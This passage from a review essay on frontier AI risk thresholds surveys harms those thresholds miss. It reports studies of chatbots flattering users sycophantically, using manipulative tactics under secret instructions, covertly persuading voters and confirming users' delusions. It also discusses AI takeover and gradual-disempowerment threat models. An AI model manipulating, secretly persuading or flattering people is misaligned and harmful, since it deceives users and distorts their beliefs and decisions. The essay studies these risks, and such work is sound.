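Some thresholds count only the danger that AI adds, and OpenAI's "net new" criterion is a strict version of this approach. The approach makes sense because holding back a model does not prevent a harm that would have happened anyway.

A small percentage increase in a common harm can do more damage than a large percentage increase in a rare one. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating increases in absolute terms because a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 percent rise in deaths from shark attacks. Suppose employers already reject 10 million applications unfairly each year. Software that raised the number by 1 percent would add 100,000 unfair rejections without creating a new kind of harm.

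The result also depends on what a developer compares the model with. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) reports that many frameworks use earlier AI systems as the baseline, and warns that this can gradually make intolerable risks seem normal. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls the practice a slippery slope. If each new model did 5 percent more harm than the last, every comparison would show only a small increase, but the harm would have risen by about 63 percent after ten models.

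### Two ways to lose $100 million

To illustrate how much a threshold might miss, suppose (the numbers are invented) that an AI model creates a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of a disaster that costs $100 billion. The expected cost is $100 million a year.

Now suppose employers use a hiring tool to screen 20 million applications a year, 2 million of them from one ethnic group. The tool wrongly rejects an extra 1 percent of that group's applications, or 20,000 a year. If each of these rejections costs the applicant $5,000 in lost pay, the total is again $100 million a year.

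Only the disaster would count under the rules described so far. Its cost is far above California's financial threshold and close to OpenAI's. The hiring tool's losses are well below both thresholds and come from 20,000 separate decisions. The tool might also be so simple that no developer would test it for dangerous capabilities.

The likelihood of the disaster plays little part. Stelling and colleagues found no numerical probabilities for specific risks in OpenAI's policy. The policy could therefore treat a disaster with a 1-in-1,000 chance the same as one with a 1-in-100,000 chance, as long as both seemed plausible, even though the second would cost only $1 million a year on average.

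*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes basing thresholds for misuse on expected harm, the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. Analysts would build scenarios, estimate the harm with and without AI, and link the difference to test scores. The same calculation works for everyday errors. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, gives the example of a model that offers wrong medical advice 1 percent of the time. If the average liability claim is $500,000, the expected cost is $5,000 per consultation. But the proposed thresholds cover people who use AI to cause harm, as in cyberattacks, so they would not apply to the hiring tool, which employers use as its maker intended.

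### Why equal averages do not settle priority

Losses that are equal on average are not necessarily equally urgent. The disaster costs nothing in most years and $100 billion in a bad one. A country could pay $100 million every year more easily than it could lose $100 billion at once, because a sudden loss can bankrupt insurers and close hospitals, which causes further losses. The disaster's probability is also much less certain than the hiring figures. If the real chance is 1 in 100, the average loss is $1 billion a year. An auditor could check the hiring tool in a few weeks, but nobody can find out the real chance of the disaster by waiting for it to happen.

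The disaster is probably also harder to undo, because the people it kills cannot be brought back. An employer can fix the software and invite rejected applicants to apply again, but it might not do so, and a missed first job can reduce someone's earnings for years.

Prevention also matters more for the $100 billion harm because few companies could pay for that much damage, so the threat of a lawsuit would not deter them enough. A large software company could pay $100 million, but it might not know whom to pay. If the tool rejected 1.6 million of the group's 2 million applications, the 20,000 extra rejections would be mixed in with the rest, and most of the applicants who lost out would have no way to prove that theirs was one of them.

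All of the hiring tool's harm falls on one group, which is a reason to give it more attention than its average cost suggests. If many employers buy the same software, it may harm the same people repeatedly. If 2,000 people each received ten of the wrongful rejections, each would lose $50,000. The harm is also unfair in a way that an equally costly accident might not be.

On balance, these considerations justify spending more to prevent the disaster than to fix the hiring tool. But a threshold used as the only rule in effect counts the tool's harm as zero, and these considerations do not justify that.

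### Small harms that make a catastrophe more likely

In this comparison, the hiring tool and the disaster are separate problems. Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that many small harms can make a catastrophe more likely or harder to survive. She writes about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or irreversible decline. On what she calls the decisive view, such a catastrophe comes from one abrupt event, usually caused by a superintelligent AI pursuing goals that conflict with human survival. On the accumulative view, it comes from "the build-up of a series of smaller, lower-severity disruptions" that weaken society until some trigger causes a permanent collapse.

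When an AI system disrupts one part of society, such as the job market, the effects spread to others, such as politics, and worsen disruptions caused by other AI systems. As this continues, institutions lose their ability to correct mistakes, so an event that they could once have handled overwhelms them.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Fake media have made public debate nearly impossible, automation has eliminated almost 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and governments that nobody trusts cannot organize a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

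This scenario gives a developer that cares only about catastrophes a reason to care about smaller harms too, because they may determine whether a society recovers from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It does not show that bias and manipulation could end civilization by themselves, since the trigger is the cyberattack, which is one of the dangers that frontier safety policies are meant to prevent.

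Kasirzadeh answers two objections. The first is that civilizations have collapsed before, and humanity has survived and recovered. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, and that COVID-19 showed how quickly a local crisis can spread. This is only a partial answer, because the pandemic did not show that such a crisis can become permanent. The second objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. She replies that people can use a model that includes the interactions to decide what to monitor. That may be true eventually, but she acknowledges that researchers have yet to identify early warning signs or test such models against historical data.

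Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, raises a more serious problem, which is that people in scenarios like Kasirzadeh's mostly watch as things get worse. People have often resisted disruptive technology, from the English textile workers who broke power looms in 1811 and 1812 to the American screenwriters who struck partly over AI in 2023. Jedlička expects similar conflict over AI, which could slow, reverse or redirect the damage. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries, but in her scenario the protests only add to the disorder. Her argument shows how a collapse could happen but gives little indication of how likely it is.

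### Gradual disempowerment

A society might also lose control of its future without a collapse. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) call this gradual disempowerment, and Jedlička discusses it alongside Kasirzadeh's scenario. In this scenario, as AI systems become better than people at most work, companies replace their employees, AI produces more of the culture that people consume, and governments rely on AI to run the state. Each decision may be sensible on its own, since a company that kept its human staff would lose business to one that did not. But governments have served their citizens partly because they needed citizens' work, and they would have less reason to do so if AI did that work instead.

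AI systems capable of this would be far more advanced than a simple hiring tool, and might well cross thresholds for weapons or AI research. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have not set a threshold for people voluntarily handing over control, so a policy could require excellent protection against bioweapons without affecting that process.

According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), the harm is existential only if people lose meaningful influence over civilization and permanently lack any realistic way to get it back. Depending on AI or temporarily delegating decisions to it is not enough. People already delegate many decisions to doctors, pilots and civil servants while keeping ways to replace them.

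*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, an essay on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, questions whether everyone would lose power in this way if AI systems did what their owners wanted. People would stop earning wages, but some would own the companies and machines, and their AI advisers could warn them that they were losing control. The essay argues that a small group of owners and officials would more likely hold most of the power. Its guess is that disempowerment of all humans, despite a solution to the technical problem of controlling AI, is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals.

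Defenders of the idea can reply that formal power does not always bring real power. Britain's tax authority collects money in the king's name, but the king has little say in how the government spends it. The example also supports the critics, because English kings lost much of their power through civil war and revolution, not unnoticed. The objection seems strong against the claim that all humans would lose control, but it is a much weaker reason not to worry, since it would be terrible for almost everyone else if a few hundred people held all the power.

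### Whether slow harms leave time to correct them

The same essay argues that much of the work on gradual disempowerment can wait. By the time an AI takeover becomes obvious, it may be too late to stop, but a gradual harm gives people time to see what is going wrong. They will understand it better later, and may also have better AI to help them. This argument applies to most harms below the thresholds.

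This argument works well for the hiring tool, because if an audit finds the bias after a year, the employer can fix it and the damage up to then is limited. The argument is weaker when people cannot see the harm or when the harm reduces their ability to respond. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people might not detect small losses of control until they have already given up their authority. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) adds that institutions get worse at judgment each time they let a machine bypass it. A benefits office that stops teaching its staff to assess claims by hand will eventually have nobody who can tell when the software is wrong.

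Experience with social media also suggests that having time to correct a slow harm helps only if someone is measuring the harm and has the power to act on the result. Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, mention the link between social media and teenage eating disorders, which people suspected long before there was good evidence. Millions of teenagers used the products in the meantime.

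### Structural risk

Companies may also leave a harm uncorrected because correcting it would cost them business. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) examine this kind of pressure in *Thinking About Risks From AI*. People usually divide AI risks into misuse, in which someone uses a system badly, and accidents, in which a system does something unintended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe add a structural perspective, which looks at how technology changes people's incentives and how existing incentives shape technology. For instance, AI can erode privacy by making personal data easier to collect and sell, even if every system works as designed.

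Incentives also contribute to harms that look like accidents. In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian. Investigators found that the car's vision system, which commentators had first blamed, detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash. But engineers had switched the brake off, a problem that a more capable vision system would not have solved. They had done this because they feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look worse than competitors' cars, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering closing the project.

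Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare structural risk to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set off the slide. In many situations, changing one person's or company's behavior would leave the risk about the same. If the maker of the hiring tool added an expensive fairness check, employers might buy a cheaper tool without one. A frontier safety policy is one company's promise, so it does little about this kind of harm unless competitors or regulators follow.

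One objection is that nearly every harm has some structural cause, so the category has no clear limits. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* acknowledges that the category would be vague even if it included only risks with especially important structural causes. Another objection is that the word lets people escape blame. In a discussion of *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah observed that "structural" suggests that no particular person or organization was at fault. Zwetsloot and Dafoe offer "structural" as an additional way to examine any risk, whereas both objections are strong if it is a separate category of risk. For example, Uber's managers can be at fault for the pressure they created, and regulators can still change the rules so that other companies have less reason to switch off the brake.

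### Three layers of evaluation

Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose a three-layer framework for testing for harms that capability thresholds miss. Each layer adds more of the context in which the AI system is used.

- Capability: what a system and its parts do when evaluators test them alone. This includes how often a model makes factual errors or repeats stereotypes, so the layer is wider than the capabilities in a frontier safety policy.
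- Human interaction: what happens when particular people use the system for particular purposes, including whether they trust it too much and whether it works equally well for everyone.
- Systemic impact: what happens to society, the economy or the environment when many people use the system.

For the hiring tool, an evaluator at the capability layer would run the paired-application test for bias. At the human interaction layer, the evaluator would watch whether recruiters ever overrule the ranking. At the systemic layer, researchers would study a whole job market to see whether the same applicants were being turned away everywhere. A tool could do well on the paired-application test and still cause harm if recruiters ignored every applicant outside its top ten.

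Weidinger and colleagues surveyed the available safety evaluations in October 2023 and found few at the second and third layers. Such evaluations are rare partly because societies are complicated, effects may take years to appear, and a company may not know a system's direct effects until after releasing it. The main objection to using the framework as a condition for release is that a developer cannot wait, for example, ten years to learn how a model affects the job market.

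Weidinger and colleagues reply that forecasts and evidence from similar technologies can give an early indication, and that evaluators can work on all three layers at once. Before selling recruiters a new version of ranking software, for example, a developer could study how they used older ones. Weidinger and colleagues also concede that evaluation will always miss some harms, especially small effects with poorly understood causes. They therefore want companies to keep monitoring systems after release, to be ready to suspend them, and to give people who are harmed a quick way to report it and get a remedy.

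## Controlled experiments on manipulation, bias and privacy

A capability threshold for manipulation makes most sense if only strong models can change people's minds. Researchers can test this by randomly assigning people to different chatbots or to none, then comparing the groups. Because the assignment is random, a clear difference between large groups almost certainly comes from the chatbots and not from the kinds of people who like to use them.

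Researchers cannot ethically cause participants serious harm, for example by talking them into a ruinous investment, so they measure stand-ins such as a changed answer on a questionnaire or the loss of a small bonus.

### Model size, training and instructions

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated a political statement on a 100-point scale, chatted for about nine minutes with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for one side, and rated the statement again. On average, the chatbots moved opinion by 9.4 points compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

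Larger models were modestly more persuasive. Each tenfold increase in training computation added about 1.6 points (uncertainty range 1.1 to 2.1). Among models that commercial developers had trained with their own methods, the researchers found no reliable link between size and persuasion.

Post-training, the further training a model gets after it has learned to predict text, often affected persuasiveness more than size did. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two were probably the same size. On the study's trend line, gaining the same 3.5 points from size alone would take about 160 times as much computation.

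The researchers also made a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, more persuasive by having a second model choose the most promising of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. This raised Llama's effect from about 6 points to about 9, about the same as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Models of that size can run on a laptop, and nobody would expect one to cross a frontier threshold. Models below the thresholds can therefore persuade people, and people without much money can make them more persuasive.

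Instructions also affected how persuasive the models were. Models told to use facts and evidence were 27 percent more persuasive than models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Some techniques from psychology did worse than the basic instruction, including moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values.

The more persuasive models and instructions tended to produce less accurate claims. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. The researchers estimated that a chatbot with the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift people's views by 15.9 points, or by 26.5 points if they initially disagreed. Nearly 30 percent of the claims in such conversations were inaccurate, compared with 16 percent on average.

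The false claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. In one test, a model told to make up information became no more persuasive. The falsehoods are more likely a side effect of producing a lot of claims quickly. They still do harm, because people come away believing them.

These results count against using a model's size or general ability to decide when persuasion has become dangerous. A developer could still measure persuasion itself and set a threshold on it, but would have to repeat the measurement after each round of post-training. The threshold also would not apply to outsiders who retrained an open model.

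### Chatbots against expert persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared newer models with expert persuaders, including 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI models still moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters did, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers from a fundraising firm.

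The debaters then spent eight hours with a tool that let them practice against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They still lost by 4.1 points. The AI normally wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters had written 54 words in about a minute and a half. The coached debaters matched its persuasiveness only when the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed.

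Its advantage therefore seems to come largely from how much information it can produce. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed. Accuracy mattered less than quantity, and participants were bad at noticing errors. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether the listener thought the persuader had lied.

An AI can be better than experts at changing minds in text, and even beat world-class debaters, while remaining below every threshold for manipulation in frontier safety policies. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no persuasion threshold, and Google's threshold depends on severe harm in high-stakes settings. Leaving this ability below the thresholds may be right when the AI is chatting about UK tax policy.

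Opinions also predict actions imperfectly. In the same study's donation experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked with the AI gave nearly 15 pence more on average than those who had talked with the canvassers. Many people would call this a good outcome, but the same skill would be useful for fraud.

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, used 17,950 responses from 14,779 people to study how conversations with AI affect attitudes and behavior. The conversations raised the share of people who signed real petitions by 19.7 percentage points. But the researchers found no evidence that the effects on attitudes and on behavior were correlated. A developer that tests only whether a model changes opinions could therefore miss one that is unusually good at getting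 people to act.

### How often a model manipulates and whether it works

Persuading someone with true and relevant facts is not manipulation. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, tried to separate the two. The researchers, from Google DeepMind, tested Gemini 3 Pro in nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a dietary supplement, and the researchers randomly assigned them to one of three arms:

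- Cards: participants read cards that favored one option, with no AI involved.
- Hidden goal: participants talked with Gemini, which had secret instructions to favor one option but also instructions not to deceive them or invent information.
- Hidden goal and manipulation: participants talked with Gemini, which had secret instructions to favor one option and to use manipulative tactics.

The researchers measured propensity by having another AI model look for eight tactics in the policy conversations, such as appeals to fear or guilt and false urgency. At least one tactic appeared in 30.3 percent of Gemini's responses when it had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8 percent when it had only the hidden goal. At the 8.8 percent rate, a conversation with five responses would have a 37 percent chance of containing at least one tactic if the responses were independent. The true figure is probably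 lower, because tactics likely cluster in certain conversations.

The researchers measured efficacy by whether people changed their beliefs or acted on them. On public policy, both versions of Gemini did better than the cards on most measures, but the instructions to manipulate gave no clear further advantage. On investments, both versions made people more likely to switch to the other fund and to stake bonus money on their choice. The manipulative version was better only at strengthening views that people already leaned towards. On supplements, only the manipulative version changed more minds than the cards did.

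Using manipulative tactics more than three times as often therefore had little effect on the outcome in two of the three subjects. Some tactics may even backfire. People were less likely to change their minds when Gemini appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it disparaged a group of people. These are only correlations, because the researchers did not assign individual tactics at random. Gemini may, for example, have appealed to fear when someone was already resisting.

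A developer that measures only whether manipulation succeeds could overlook a model that often tries to frighten people but usually fails. Akbulut and colleagues argue that such attempts are harmful in themselves because they do not respect a person's ability to reason. An experiment cannot settle this moral claim, but it is plausible. Most people would object to a doctor who used false urgency to sell them a treatment, even if they refused the treatment.

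The study has several limits. Gemini had a hidden goal in both AI arms, so 8.8 percent is not its rate of manipulation in everyday use. The efficacy measure counts all changes of mind, including those that followed from good arguments. The supplements and funds were fictitious, and the cards were unusually effective for supplements, which may partly explain Gemini's weak result on that topic. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), Google DeepMind's summary of the research, also warns that behavior in a laboratory does not necessarily predict behavior in the real world.

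Google uses these methods to test models under its frontier policy, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists manipulation as one of four risk domains. But it is hard to tell from the experiments whether a model has reached the policy's threshold. Suppose a model doubled the odds that people would stake a £1 bonus on a risky fund. Nobody could calculate from this whether the model would cause severe harm if a criminal used it on pensioners. The study also covers only one model, so it cannot show whether manipulation grows with capability.

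Models' willingness to manipulate does not seem to depend only on their ability. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, published by the research organization FAR.AI, reports that in August 2025 GPT-4o, Claude 4 Opus and two Gemini models almost always tried to persuade when asked to argue for controversial or conspiratorial claims. In the paper's later comparison, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had improved, while Google's had become worse. If willingness depended mainly on ability, newer models from all three companies would probably have changed in the same direction.

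### Sycophancy

Chatbots can also distort people's judgment through sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to flatter users or endorse what they say and do. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Other forum members had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51 percent of cases.

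To test whether sycophancy affects people, the researchers asked 800 participants to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of their actions. After eight exchanges, participants with the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale than the others did. They were also about half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship.

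In a separate experiment with imagined conflicts, some participants were told that the advice came from a human and others that it came from an AI. Participants trusted the supposed AI less, but its flattery affected their judgment just as much. Labeling messages as AI-generated would therefore probably not protect people from sycophancy.

The main weakness of the live experiment is that it had no neutral chatbot, so some of the difference may have come from the disapproving chatbot making people more apologetic. The researchers considered a neutral version but found that people often took neutral replies as agreement. They also measured what participants intended to do, not whether anyone apologized.

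*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week experiment with 1,364 Americans. Participants either used no AI or discussed personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot. By the end, the sycophantic group was nearly as inclined to seek advice from the chatbot as from close friends and family. Its members were also less satisfied with their social lives than the neutral group, with ratings of 5.51 and 5.70 out of 7 respectively.

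The difference is small, and the researchers had registered the measure in advance as exploratory, so the result needs confirming. People in the sycophantic group did not spend less time with others, but they felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives. A statistical analysis suggested that this explained part of their lower satisfaction. After three weeks with a chatbot that never disagrees with them, people may feel less understood by friends who sometimes do.

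These effects probably came from the behavior the developer chose and had little to do with the model's ability. The chatbots had the same instructions about tone and style, and differed only in how they were told to respond to people's views. A test of what the underlying model could do would have given no reason to worry about one version more than another.

Companies have a commercial reason to make their chatbots sycophantic. Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three chatbots unlabeled, and 54.6 percent most wanted to keep using the sycophantic one. Cheng and colleagues found that people trusted sycophantic models more and were more inclined to use them again. A developer that trains its models on users' ratings may unintentionally make them more sycophantic.

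### Testing for bias and privacy violations

Paired-application tests for bias follow the same logic. If a hiring tool ranks two applications differently when only the name differs, the cause must be either the name or randomness in the tool. The tester can measure that randomness by submitting identical copies.

Pairing makes small biases much easier to detect. Suppose a tool rejects 80 percent of applications from one group and 81 percent of equally good applications from another. With unrelated applications, a tester would need about 25,000 from each group to have an 80 percent chance of finding the gap by the usual statistical standard. Now suppose the tester uses pairs of applications that differ only in the name, and the tool rejects only the second group's application in 2 percent of pairs and only the first group's in 1 percent. About 2,400 pairs would then give the same chance of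 finding the gap, while a test with 100 pairs would probably miss it.

To learn whether bias grows with capability, researchers could run the same pairs through models of different sizes that had received the same post-training, as Hackenburg and colleagues did for persuasion. Without that control, a large model might look fairer only because its developer had trained it more carefully. Names are also an imperfect signal of ethnicity because they can suggest age or social class too. The result would apply only to the one tool and kind of job tested.

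A chatbot can also affect some groups more than others while behaving the same way towards everyone. In the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, participants in India differed significantly from those in the US or UK in 22 of 24 comparisons. Participants in India strengthened their beliefs less often on health and public policy, but were more likely to commit to an action. A developer that tested only in the UK could therefore misjudge the harm to users in India.

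The most useful evidence on privacy in the persuasion experiments comes from Hackenburg and colleagues, who gave some models information about the participant, including age, gender and political views. They tried several ways of using this information, which raised persuasion by only 0.43 points on average and never by more than one point. This is evidence against the common belief that a chatbot needs a detailed profile of someone to change that person's politics. Profiling can still cause harm without persuasion, for example by helping a stalker learn where someone lives.

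An experiment on profiling would instead measure a skill that a threshold could track, like finding a street from a holiday photo. This skill could well improve as models get better at noticing small clues in text. Researchers could take comments by volunteers whose home city and age they know, remove the obvious clues, and ask a model to guess both. They would need to compare the model with human investigators and with a simple rule. If 70 percent of the volunteers lived in London, always guessing London would be right 70 percent of the time. The experiment would still not show how often people use chatbots to find strangers.

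The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that supported the comparison with expert persuaders, does not allow researchers to share most of the transcripts. Hackenburg and colleagues explain that transcripts often contain personal data, and that people could use transcripts with recorded results to train more persuasive models. A company that runs a popular chatbot may hold far more of this material than any researcher.

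### From the laboratory to everyday use

In the persuasion experiments described so far, the researchers paid participants and chose the topic. One such experiment was about the 2024 US presidential election. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that about six minutes with a chatbot that favored Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. A shift of that size might matter in a close election if it lasted and many voters had such conversations.

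Some of the persuasive effect probably would not last. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people who had talked with an AI or a human persuader five to ten months earlier. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The AI also had no detectable effect on a new donation to Save the Children. A single conversation seems to have only a small lasting effect, but someone who uses a chatbot every day could hear the same argument many times.

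Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested covert AI persuasion on 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants first spent four weeks getting used to a general-purpose assistant built by the researchers. For the next eight weeks, some used a version that secretly argued against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation, while the others used an ordinary version. At the end, some of those with the ordinary version had one openly persuasive conversation about the same policy.

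The single open conversation had an effect of 0.36 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), about ten times the 0.034 from eight weeks of secret persuasion. These effects are equivalent to changes of 21 percentage points and one percentage point in support for a basic income of $1,500 a month.

After five weeks, only a third of the people using the secret version had seen any mention of basic income. The share rose to 60 percent after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the assistant. Even if the whole effect came from that 60 percent, it would average only 0.057 standard deviations per person. Velez and colleagues conclude that ordinary survey experiments probably overstate the political danger of chatbots, because a chatbot cannot force anyone to have a long argument about policy.

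This is the best evidence against the more alarming readings of the persuasion research, but it does not rule out the danger. The margin of error for the one-point effect runs from 1.6 points in the wrong direction to 3.7 points in the intended one, and some elections are decided by less than that. The assistant also mentioned basic income at most once per relevant conversation, and a company less worried about discovery could push harder.

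Another result suggests that people may be more easily influenced when they bring up the subject themselves. During the first four weeks, the researchers paid participants to ask the assistant about social media. Some used a version instructed to present social media favorably, and their views of it became 0.168 standard deviations more favorable than those of participants who used a balanced version. Most of the difference remained three weeks later. Few people ask a chatbot about basic income, but many ask which coat to buy or whether to forgive a friend. Because users raise these subjects themselves, the weak result for secret political persuasion may not apply to them.

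Experiments can show that a chatbot caused a change, and usually how large the change was over minutes or weeks. They cannot show how often people get manipulative or sycophantic replies in ordinary use, because the researchers decide what the chatbot does. They are also poorly suited to studying harm that develops over years. Eight weeks is long for an experiment, but a teenager might confide in a sycophantic assistant throughout secondary school. Researchers could not ethically assign teenagers to such an assistant for six years, and the company would have replaced the model many times before the study ended.

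## What is measured in deployed systems

Only the companies that run chatbots can see most of what people ask and how the chatbots reply. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published figures from their users' conversations, and outside groups collect news reports of harm caused by AI systems. Nobody assigned these users to a chatbot at random, so this evidence is much more useful for showing how often something happens than why it happens.

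### Disempowerment in Claude conversations

The largest study of this kind, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), covers 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. It looked for "situational disempowerment", the extent to which a person's beliefs are false, their value judgments are not really their own, or their actions do not fit their values.

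Suppose a woman shows a chatbot three text messages from her boyfriend. The chatbot could tell her he is clearly a narcissist, which nobody could know from three messages. It could decide for her that his behavior is unforgivable. It could also write a breakup message that sounds nothing like her, which she sends unchanged.

A transcript rarely reveals what someone truly values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They compare this to a doctor's power over a patient, which creates a potential for harm even when the doctor uses it well. They rated each kind of potential as none, mild, moderate or severe. *Disempowerment Patterns in Real-World AI Usage*, a summary of the study, gives the rates of severe cases:

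- Reality distortion, about 1 in 1,300 conversations: in severe cases, the chatbot confirms a delusion or makes up information.
- Value judgment distortion, about 1 in 2,100: the user systematically hands moral judgments to the chatbot.
- Action distortion, about 1 in 6,000: the user hands over many decisions in different parts of life.

For a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, the first rate would mean about 76,000 severe cases daily.

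Claude Haiku 4.5 removed clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest on a four-level scale. More than 95 percent of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but a model that rated every moderate case as severe could still pass that test. The rates of severe cases are therefore rough estimates, and Sharma and colleagues warn against treating them as precise.

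The researchers also looked for signs that potential disempowerment had become actual. They found that users had adopted a distorted belief in 0.048 percent of conversations and had taken an action at odds with their values in 0.018 percent. Most users with distorted beliefs still held them. Some users had sent messages written by Claude to partners or relatives and immediately regretted it. Others had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. The true rates are probably higher, because someone who regrets following a chatbot's advice has little reason to go back and say so.

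About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software development. Software made up about 40 percent of all conversations, which lowers Claude's average. A companion app could have a much higher average even if its model behaved the same as Claude on every subject.

### The trend and the users' ratings

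Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the trend data come from more than 500,000 conversations that users rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose over the period, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10 percent. Signs of actual disempowerment rose in the summer and then fell.

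The rise began around the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it continued gradually for months, so the new models are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Users also talked more about high-risk subjects such as relationships, but this does not fully explain the rise, because the rates rose within those subjects too.

A change in who gives ratings could produce a similar trend. Suppose 1,000 rated conversations include 50 with disempowerment potential and 400 complaints about broken code. If a better model halves the complaints, 800 rated conversations remain, and the share with disempowerment potential rises from 5 to 6.25 percent even though Claude treats those users the same way. Sharma and colleagues consider several explanations plausible and do not choose between them.

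Users gave conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm a thumbs up more often than average. They also gave above-average ratings when they had actually adopted a distorted belief, presumably because they did not know it was distorted. Ratings were well below average when the chatbot had affected users' actions or value judgments, because the researchers often identified those cases by the users' regret. A company that relied on ratings would therefore get some warning about harmful actions, such as sending a bad breakup message, but very little about delusions.

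Developers often train chatbots with a preference model, a program that predicts which replies people would prefer. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 test conversations and kept the 360 most likely to provoke disempowering replies. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times and used a standard preference model to pick the best answers. The answers it picked were disempowering about as often as the others. Training with that model would probably not make disempowering replies much more common, but it would not fix the problem.

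### Newer figures on sycophancy

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) measures how often Claude tells people what they want to hear. Anthropic sampled 1 million conversations from March and April 2026, kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users, and analyzed 37,657 in which people asked for guidance about their own lives. Claude was sycophantic in 9 percent of these, according to a passage that the software developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes on his blog. The rate was 25 percent in conversations about relationships and 38 percent in those about spirituality.

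The overall figure is far below the 51 percent that Cheng and colleagues found, but the two results may be compatible because theirs covers only people whom others had judged to be in the wrong. If a fifth of the people who ask Claude for guidance are in the wrong and Claude sides with half of them, it would be sycophantic in 10 percent of conversations.

Anthropic also changed its training. In a stress test, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6. The models continued real conversations in which earlier versions of Claude had been sycophantic. If Opus 4.6 produced some of those conversations, the test was harder for it than for Opus 4.7, which may explain part of the improvement. The improvement in everyday use could be larger or smaller.

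### Distress among ChatGPT users

OpenAI counts people as well as messages. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates the share of users who show three kinds of warning signs in a given week. Platformer, a technology newsletter, reported at the time that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so even a very small share is many people.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People, out of 800 million | Fall in undesired replies on hard tests | Fall in undesired replies in real use |
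|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 89% | 65% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 61% | 65% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 94% | About 80% |

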